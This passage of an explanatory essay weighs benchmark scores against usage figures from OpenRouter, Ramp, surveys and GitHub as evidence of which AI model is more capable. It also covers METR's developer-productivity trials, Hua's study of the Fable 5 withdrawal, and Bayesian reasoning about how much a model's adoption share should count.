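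Safeguards may explain part of Fable's lower score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the model handed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis kept those answers, so the score it gave Fable 5 reflected both models. Vals AI published one set of scores with the Opus 4.8 answers and one without.

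A rerun therefore measures the performance a customer gets, which can be lower than the underlying model's. The difference is usually small. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored within one to three points of each other on most tests outside the restricted subjects.

Outside testing supports the broad claim that Fable 5.2 is a leading model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the highest score of 74 models. Franzen reports 59 for Carbon. But at the max setting, Fable took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, more than any other model on the list.

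Rerunning a benchmark can't repair its broken tasks or show how the models would do on work the vendor left out of its table. New tasks are more useful for that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Outsiders can also test a model that isn't public only on terms they agree with the vendor. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 without payment and wrote a summary for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR discloses these terms, but they give a vendor more influence than it has over a test of a public model.

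### Sorting a claimed lead

1. Write down the claim. "Claude Code with Fable 5.2 beats Codex with GPT-6 Astra" is a claim about products. "Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra" is about models and needs stronger evidence.

2. Check that both models did the same version of the same tasks under the same grading rule. If they didn't, or if the rival has no score, the row is uninformative. CyScenarioBench belongs here.

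3. Compare the lead with chance. If it is less than about two standard errors, or if nobody can work out the error, it is undetermined. Fable's lead on FrontierSWE v2 belongs here.

4. List every difference in scaffold, effort, limits and instructions that could have helped the leader. For a claim about models, the lead is undetermined if those differences could plausibly account for it. For a claim about products, the native scaffolds are part of what is being compared, but unequal limits still count. Differences that helped the loser make the lead more convincing.

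5. Look for a second benchmark of similar work, preferably one that somebody other than the vendor chose and ran. If the lead has passed the earlier checks and the same model wins there too, treat it as supported for that kind of work and those settings. If the order reverses, go back to undetermined.

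## What usage figures count

Usage figures record what people did with models in their own work, so they are an appealing check on a vendor's table. But each figure counts only one thing, such as tokens, requests, dollars or code changes, and covers only the customers of whoever collected it. The choice of unit or sample can change which model ranks first.

Suppose that in one week model A processes 10 trillion tokens at $0.50 per million, and model B processes 1 trillion at $10 per million. A's users pay $5 million and B's pay $10 million, so A has 91% of the tokens and 33% of the spending. A journalist could truthfully report either that A is ten times as popular or that B earns twice as much.

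Neither share measures how much work the models finished. If an agent needed 5 million tokens to solve a task with A and 500,000 with B, each model solved 2 million tasks that week. A's users paid $2.50 per task and B's paid $5.

### What passes through OpenRouter

OpenRouter's rankings are probably the most quoted source of token counts. The company lets developers reach models from dozens of labs through one interface. A developer normally picks a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that hosts it. OpenRouter takes about 5% of what developers spend, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, so it earns more when they send more work through it.

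*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm a16z, describes OpenRouter's request records. Each record includes the time, the model, the host and the total number of input and output tokens, but the researchers had no access to the text. To find out what people use models for, OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. An agent's prompt usually opens with the scaffold's standing instructions, so the label may describe the scaffold better than the task.

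OpenRouter's main leaderboard ranks models by tokens, while a separate market-share chart counts requests. Free and paid versions of a model appear separately, and requests that a customer keeps private don't appear. OpenRouter says of its rankings, "None of them measures users or spend", and adds that they do not rank models by accuracy or reasoning ability.

In the week to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first with 77.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as the next model. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.8 trillion and GPT-6 Luna sixth with 7.4 trillion. The order changes quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna led OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* in mid-September but was out of the top ten by December.

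As in the example of A and B, real prices differ enough that a model's share of tokens can be far from its share of spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. These figures imply that an average token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

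OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market for running language models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated its share at just under 1% in 2025. Their other figures suggest that customers spent about $180 million through OpenRouter that year, in a market worth between $35 billion and $60 billion, which would put its share of revenue even lower, at 0.3% to 0.5%. OpenRouter's token count has since grown 25-fold and its spending ninefold, but the rest of the market has grown too, so its share may now be higher or lower than the 1% estimate.

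Nagle and Yue's market also leaves out chatbots and similar subscription products. A developer who uses Claude Code or Codex on a monthly plan normally sends requests straight to the vendor, so OpenRouter's data exclude them. The data also exclude models that people run on their own computers. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from Mozilla.ai, argues that this hides much of the use of small models. Mozilla.ai promotes its own tool for tracking such use, but the point is correct. OpenRouter's customers want easy access to many models, and they probably care more about price than the average buyer.

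### Why token counts mislead for agents

OpenRouter sorts its customers' API keys, the codes that identify their software, by how they are used. A key counts as agentic if it scores high enough on seven signals, including how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of the tokens and 54% of the spending, but only 21% of the requests. A ranking by tokens therefore mostly reflects use by agents, unlike a ranking by requests.

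People often confuse tokens with requests. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a 30th straight week in first place for Chinese models, but its "call volume" counts tokens. The lead is much less clear in requests. In the week of 19 October, the five Chinese developers that OpenRouter listed separately together received 45.7% of requests.

Token counts come mostly from agents, but they are an imperfect way to compare models for agentic work because agents re-send their history at every step. In October, the average agentic request used 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a key that OpenRouter classified as human. Input made up 99% of agentic tokens.

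Because of this re-sending, tokens grow faster than the number of steps. If the scaffold sends s tokens of instructions with every request, and each step adds d tokens to the history, a run of n steps uses

ns + dn(n − 1)/2

input tokens, as long as the scaffold doesn't shorten the history. With s = 10,000 and d = 2,000, a run of 50 steps uses about 3 million tokens and a run of 100 steps about 11 million. A model that takes twice as many steps to do the same job would therefore show nearly four times the usage.

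Wordiness has a similar effect. If a model writes 500 unnecessary tokens in its first reply and they stay in the history, they add 50,000 tokens to a 100-step run. Tokens per solved task can also differ severalfold between scaffolds running the same model. Failed attempts count in full. A user who runs an agent three times before giving up adds three runs to the model's total, but would have added only one if the first had succeeded.

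Token counts also give cheap and expensive tokens equal weight. OpenRouter reports that its customers pay nearly 8 times as much for new input as for cached input, and 28 times as much for output. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, attributes 33% of the year's fall in average price to greater use of caching. Some of the growth in tokens therefore comes from agents processing their earlier work again at the lower cached price. Measuring spending accounts for these price differences, but spending still rises when an agent takes unnecessary steps.

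### Free periods, routing and large apps

A free offer can lift a model several places for a few days. In a weekly ranking from late October, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash came fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times its total for the week before. It averaged 1.8 trillion tokens a day that week, but in the ranking for the latest day it was not in the top ten, where the tenth model had only 0.6 trillion. The paid version's usage had doubled in a day, and it ranked ninth.

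The free offer had probably ended or become more limited. By early December, the paid version was processing 4.6 trillion tokens a week, just over a third of what the free version had processed in its big week. The offer may have won MiniMax some lasting customers, but the October ranking greatly overstated how much people would use the model at its normal price.

One app can have a similar effect. Aigazine's *GLM5 drives Kilo Code to process 313B tokens in single day* describes a day when the coding agent Kilo Code rose to first place among OpenRouter's apps. GLM-5 accounted for about 222 billion of Kilo Code's 313 billion tokens, or 71%, and the model's developer, Z.ai, had offered temporary free access. Aigazine is a minor outlet, but it cites screenshots of the leaderboard.

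OpenRouter's September list of apps shows how concentrated the traffic can be. One app, Hermes Agent, processed 1.6 trillion tokens, about 35% of the total for the ten largest apps that had agreed to tracking. Its makers could move the model rankings by changing the app's default model, even if no user had compared the old model with the new one.

Usage figures also include requests for which a router, rather than a person, chose the model. A router is software that often sends easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Sacra describes routing as a standard feature of coding tools and deployment platforms. Token counts for routed requests reflect the router's rule, and a change to that rule can redirect many customers' requests at once.

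### What businesses pay for

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Its adoption rate counts a business as an AI company's customer if the business paid that company anything in a given month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist, and Ramp sells a product for managing spending on tokens, so it gains from companies' interest in AI spending.

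An adoption rate counts a firm with one subscription the same as one that spends millions. This is a serious limitation because Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending shares avoid this problem but mostly reflect those few heavy users. They are also closer to a measure of coding, since engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

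Ramp's data leave out employees who use free AI tools or pay from personal accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the data also omit AI features built into other software. Google includes AI in its office software, which may be one reason it had only 1.9% of token spending in Ramp's data in late October.

On OpenRouter, Google did far better. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's. Google received 51.5% of customers' combined spending on the two companies' models, after the launch of Gemini 4 Neon, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). A lead that narrow, just after a launch, could easily come from people trying out the new model.

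Vercel, which hosts web applications, sells a service similar to OpenRouter's and publishes figures for both tokens and spending. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending and 30% of tokens in July. An earlier edition ranked Anthropic first in spending and Google first in tokens. Both rankings cover the same customers, so only the unit of measurement can explain the different leaders.

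### Different leaders in the same week

In late October, Ramp and OpenRouter published figures for almost the same week:

| Measure | Leader | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, requests, week beginning 19 October | DeepSeek | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Ramp, tokens, week ending 23 October | Anthropic | 59.8% | 0.2% |
| Ramp, token spending, week ending 23 October | Anthropic | 60.5% | Not listed |

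The difference between requests and tokens can't explain this disagreement. DeepSeek was also far ahead in OpenRouter's token ranking from about the same time, with 52.8 trillion tokens for its two leading models against 8.2 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the disagreement must come from who is in each sample. Ramp's token data come from American businesses that have connected their AI accounts to its spending software, and Ramp cautions that they don't represent all the AI spending it sees. OpenRouter has customers worldwide, and more than half of its usage in 2025 came from outside the United States.

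The two companies' figures also differ when both measure spending. Kharazian's *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026) puts open-source models at about 1% of business AI spending, excluding models that companies host themselves. On OpenRouter, open-weight models receive roughly a quarter of spending.

Ramp's figures for open models depend on what counts as use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) estimates that 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use open models. It counts any business that pays a routing platform such as OpenRouter as a user of open models, but says the true figure is probably lower because those platforms also sell closed models.

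An American company choosing a supplier more closely resembles Ramp's sample, and a small developer building a low-cost app OpenRouter's. Neither sample gives a sound estimate of any model's share of worldwide use.

Differences in definition can also make compatible findings look contradictory. OpenRouter's figure of 79% agentic tokens doesn't show that most AI now works unattended, because a developer who supervises a coding agent all day at work still has an agentic key by OpenRouter's definition. The figure is therefore consistent with Kharazian's finding that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly tokens in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sundays' share of ordinary card transactions.

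### Surveys, active users and marked code

Surveys can cover companies whose payments and requests don't appear in any platform's data. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey of chief information officers at large companies from around the start of 2026. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. Ramp's figures showed Anthropic ahead by October, but the two sources cover different companies, which may explain the change as much as the passage of time does. a16z invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in how the market looks.

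An information officer may not know which model the company's programmers prefer. Surveying developers directly avoids that problem, but a typical survey counts someone who tries a model once a month the same as someone who uses it all day. If respondents can name several tools, the results show how many people use each one, which can be very different from how much work they do with it.

Vendors of coding tools sometimes publish their number of active users. Unlike token counts, this figure doesn't rise when an agent wastes steps, because each person is counted once. But "active" could mean one request a month or daily work, and the total may include people on free plans. The vendor chooses both the definition and when to publish.

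People who use the same tool may also use different models. Liu and Han ran models from several companies in Claude Code, and ordinary customers can do the same through OpenRouter. Claude Code was the second-largest app on OpenRouter's September list, with 791 billion tokens, but that total doesn't show how many of those tokens Claude models processed.

Another approach is to count commits, which are saved changes to a program. Some AI tools add a line to a commit's description naming themselves as co-author. Antipov (2026), in *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз*, reports an analysis of such metadata on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, which found that the share of commits with AI involvement grew tenfold in a year. This method favours tools that add this line by default, and it misses code that a developer copies from a chat window. Part of any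 increase may also come from more tools adding the line.

GitHub publishes its own figures in its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). The number of agent-drafted requests rose about sixfold to 110 million. Their share grew about 2.4 times, so the total number of pull requests must have grown about two and a half times.

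GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells its own coding agent, Copilot. Constantin (2026) reports the 40% figure in *GitHub Universe*, alongside the launch of a new product, Copilot Fusion, at GitHub's annual conference. The figure is good evidence that developers now use agents on a very large scale, but it combines all agents, so it can't be used to rank the models behind them. It also counts drafts, including those a maintainer later rejected.

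## How much adoption says about capability

Benchmark builders have to guess what people will want from a model. Developers can try two models on their own code, with their own vague instructions, and see which one finishes the job. A bad choice costs them money, and when a better model comes out, they can often switch by changing one line in a settings file. If all of this holds, a model's usage share reflects the results of thousands of private tests that no outsider could afford to run.

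Developers' choices can together show which model is better even if each developer's test is poor. Suppose model A completes 55% of some kind of task and model B completes 50%. A developer who tries each model on 20 tasks will see A finish more of them about 56% of the time and B finish more about 32% of the time, with a tie otherwise. But if 1,000 developers each ran this test independently, chose the winner and flipped a coin after a tie, about 620 would choose A. Together they would have run 20,000 tasks with each model, far more than the 800 or so that a tester needs to detect a five-point gap.

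Averaging over many people removes only the errors they make independently. If B costs a tenth as much, or is the default in a popular tool, that shifts developers' choices in the same direction. In this example, an influence that moved just 13% of the developers from A to B would reverse the result. Adoption is therefore better evidence of capability when these shared influences are small compared with the effect of capability.

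### Paying more for the same score

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matched OpenRouter's usage data with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. It also studied business customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models. Open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same scores.

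Closed models kept more than half of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025, even though they cost far more than open models with the same benchmark scores. If buyers cared only about price and benchmark scores, the closed models should have lost nearly all their customers. The study's introduction puts the open models' share "consistently below 30%", but its more detailed figures show a rise from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then a fall back to 25% by December.

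Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations, which the data can't separate. The scores may miss differences in capability that users notice. Or users may avoid open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer customer support, in which case usage reflects much besides capability.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, described the same puzzle a few months earlier. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Yet Claude cost more ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without extended thinking, against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, a stronger brand or a closer fit with the apps. Limited supply may also have mattered, because OpenRouter at first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro only in a free version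 that capped requests.

By November 2026, open-weight models had 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, reversing the pattern of 2025. Open models have improved since 2025, but developers also use agents far more, which makes a large price difference harder to ignore. The change in share alone doesn't show which mattered more.

There is better evidence that capability moves demand. Demirer and colleagues ranked all of OpenRouter's tokens by the benchmark score of the model that processed them. The score of the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. The average input price stayed close to $1 per million tokens, even though the price of any given level of capability fell steeply. Customers could have saved money by keeping their old models, but on the whole they paid about the same for better ones.

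Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since newer models tend to score higher at every price. In December, 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the top score was above 0.7. The trend shows that customers value improvement from one generation to the next, but it is much weaker evidence about how two rival models released in the same month compare.

### What else moves adoption

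The effect of price is easiest to see when several companies host the same open model, because the weights are identical. Demirer and colleagues found that a host charging 1% less handled about 1.1% more tokens. Developers didn't make all of those choices themselves, because OpenRouter's software picks a host when the customer hasn't, based partly on price.

People may avoid a model they know to be excellent because it is slow. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first token in the tests that put it at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. That delay is fine for a job that runs overnight, but a programmer waiting for each response might reasonably use a weaker model all day and turn to Fable only when the weaker one fails.

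Sometimes a company's rules determine which model it uses before anyone there has tested one. During the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Azure sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so a firm that had approved only Azure had no approved way to use Claude, however good it was. Hosts also differ in how they store and use customers' data, which can rule out a cheap model for a bank or a hospital.

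Governments can also change how much a model is used. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used pull requests in which Claude Code recorded a model's name to track 297 developers who had already started using Fable 5. The model's share of those pull requests fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, although its capability had not changed.

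Defaults and bundling affect adoption less visibly. A developer who keeps an app's default model, or a business that gets Google's AI with its office software, may never compare it with the alternatives.

Release timing affects a model's usage share because developers try new models partly out of curiosity. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February. A share measured in the week after a launch includes usage by many people who are still deciding whether to keep using the model.

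Developers switch quickly, but often to a newer model from the same company. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, its use replaced that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely fell. This may be because Claude's customers wanted the best coding model and had already chosen Claude for that reason. It may also be because moving to the next Claude model requires no new contract, no new security review and little rewriting of prompts.

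Demirer and colleagues' Azure data suggest that most firms don't compare models continuously. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. The researchers think the remaining usage was mainly experimentation. A firm that tests four models carefully and then settles on the best would produce the same figures as a firm that tries a second model once out of curiosity. Azure's records also omit anything the same firm bought from Amazon or directly from Anthropic.

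This is compatible with Fradkin's finding that one app's users often use many different models. Cline has thousands of users, so its total usage would look varied even if each user only ever used one model.

Scaffold quality affects adoption too. A developer who tries GPT in a setup tuned for Claude may reject the model because of the setup. Hua also mentions a quality problem in Claude Code that affected Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from 16 to 20 April 2026. Anyone who gave up on Opus during those days was reacting partly to the scaffold.

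Many jobs also don't need a leading model. Demirer and colleagues found that the models people used for programming in late 2025 had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve kinds of use. Claude led in programming until it was overtaken by Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI sold as a fast and cheap alternative. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 journal version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again conclude that no model dominates across uses. A cheap model can lead in translation because it is good enough for that work, so a buyer can infer almost nothing from its lead about whether it can repair a payment system.

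### Whether developers can tell which model is better

Even developers with no contract, habits or budget limit will choose the better model only if they notice that it works better. METR's first randomised trial, from early 2025, is the best-known reason to doubt that they will. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

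The AI tools in that trial are now very old, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant because it concerns people, but it doesn't carry over directly to a choice between two models. Working with an agent may feel easier than working alone, and a developer could mistake less effort for less time. Working with one agent feels much like working with another, so part of that error should cancel when comparing them. But the difference between two models is also much smaller than the overall effect of using AI, and a developer who misjudges whether AI speeds them up or slows them down isn't likely to notice a five-point difference between models.

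METR tried to update the result in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

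Becker and colleagues consider their own data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves nothing on seven and nine hours on each of the other three, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 73. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

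METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some participants for reasons unrelated to AI. And some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using values deliberately chosen to be on the high side, and gets an overall speed-up of 20%. That figure is meant as a rough guide to how much selection could matter, rather than a best guess.

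The refusal to work without AI is fairly strong evidence of adoption, because these people turned down money. It is evidence that they valued having an agent, but it doesn't show that they could rank Claude and GPT. Surveys aren't conclusive either. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, and their median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

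### What happened when developers lost Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 let Hua observe the same people with and without the model. Most of them moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared the change in their results with the change among 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, so anything that affected everyone on the same dates should cancel out.

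Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary Claude upgrades. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points after they switched (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Over six upgrades, the number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%.

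Hua concludes that gains on coding benchmarks didn't lead to more finished work, but the measure used makes that conclusion less secure. Before the upgrades, developers already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of the merged ones themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. A model could halve the time needed for each change, or produce cleaner code, without raising the merge rate. The weekly count is more sensitive to saved time, but its interval still includes a gain of 10%.

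Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which more than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work. Developers also didn't seem to give the new models harder jobs, since the length of their descriptions and the share of new features stayed about the same. If Hua is right, these developers switched models without trying them on tasks hard enough to show a difference in capability.

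In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it accounted for only 26.9% of the same people's pull requests that named a model, down from 82.3% three weeks earlier in June. Hua had picked these people because they tried Fable 5 in its first three days, when curiosity was at its highest, so some fall was likely. Speed and usage limits may also have contributed, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned.

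### How far a usage share should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much to learn from a usage share. Suppose somebody has no idea which of two models is more capable, so the chance that it is A is 50%. Suppose also that the more capable of two models has the larger share 60% of the time. This 60% is an assumption, not a measurement. After learning that A has the larger share, the chance that A is more capable is

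(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

So the opinion moves only from 50% to 60%. A's larger usage share multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If a good test had already given A an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1), the usage share would raise it to about 86%. If the test had instead given B an 80% chance, A's larger share would lower B's chance to about 73%. Usage evidence of this strength can adjust the result of a good test but shouldn't overturn it.

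Several rankings that agree are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are far from independent. The same prices, launches and press coverage affect OpenRouter's token counts, Ramp's payments and a developer survey. Five independent rankings would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and bring the chance to 88%, but rankings with shared influences would raise it less.

The calculation changes if one model is much cheaper. These percentages are also invented:

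| | Cheap model has more tokens | Expensive model has more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| If the cheap model is more capable | 95% | 5% |
| If the expensive model is more capable | 70% | 30% |

If the odds are even at first, a lead in adoption for the cheap model raises the chance that it is more capable to only 58%, because it would probably have led even if it were less capable. A lead for the expensive model raises its chance to 86%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's popularity in 2025, at more than twice Gemini's price, is therefore stronger evidence of capability than a free model's week near the top of the table.

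Someone with enough data could replace the assumed 60% with an estimate by counting, across many past pairs of models, how often the one that did better on private tests also had the larger share. The estimate would probably be well above 60% for models released two years apart and near 50% for close rivals.

### When adoption is better evidence

Developers switching between equally priced models is better evidence about capability than market share, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, a lower price. Claude 4 Sonnet launched at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and immediately took over much of its use. Demand for the older model remained substantial, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models differed in ways public benchmarks miss, though inertia could also partly explain that demand. For this kind of comparison, the prices have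 to be equal per finished task, not per token.

Retention excludes developers who tried a model only out of curiosity or because it was free. If 60 of every 100 developers who try model A still use it at full price eight weeks later, and only 30 do so with model B, that difference is better evidence of capability than the number who tried each. But long contracts also raise retention, so the best developers to count are those who have both models available and can choose between them every day.

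A blind comparison removes the influence of brand and expectation. A team can hide the models' names, give both the same real task and ask a developer which result they would rather keep. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win at least 27 of 40 comparisons only about 4% of the time. The team should use the same scaffold for both, since a familiar style of progress message could reveal which model is which.

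Use on hard tasks is informative because easy ones don't separate the models. If a developer does routine work with a cheap model and switches to an expensive one whenever the cheap one gets stuck, that suggests the developer finds the expensive model more capable, which total token counts wouldn't show. But this habit can make success rates misleading, because the stronger model gets the harder jobs. On seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 than for those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points, which chance could explain.

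### Assigning the models at random

The surest way to remove the influence of price, habit and brand is to assign people a model instead of letting them choose. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

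The design also avoids many of the problems that spoiled the 2025 follow-up. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to refuse, and they don't choose the tasks, so they can't hold any back. The design measures how useful a model is to a person, which is what most buyers want to know. Benchmarks of unattended agents and usage shares don't measure this directly.

A speed-up of 1.8 times doesn't mean the results were 1.8 times better, because if progress on the script slows after the first few hours, a small difference in the final running time can correspond to several hours of work. The pilot also used a single optimisation task with a clear score, which is the kind of work current models do best. Both models come from Anthropic and were released about four months apart, so the result doesn't show that the method could distinguish between two close rivals.

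The large speed-up is compatible with Hua's finding of almost no change. Hua's developers worked on everyday tasks they chose themselves, and mostly fell back on Opus 4.8, a newer model than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot. They also finished nearly everything they started, so Fable 5 could have saved them hours without changing how many pull requests they merged.

Cost is the main obstacle to running such experiments more often. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that paying engineers to do 50 one-hour tasks with a new model would cost around $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field like cybersecurity. It suggests using two or three engineers per task. With three per task for each model, comparing two models would cost about $60,000, against roughly $7,000 for Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs of two models in four scaffolds. A company with 20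 engineers can run a cheaper version by randomly assigning each engineer one of two models every week and recording how long comparable jobs take. That would detect a difference as large as METR's much sooner than one of a few per cent.
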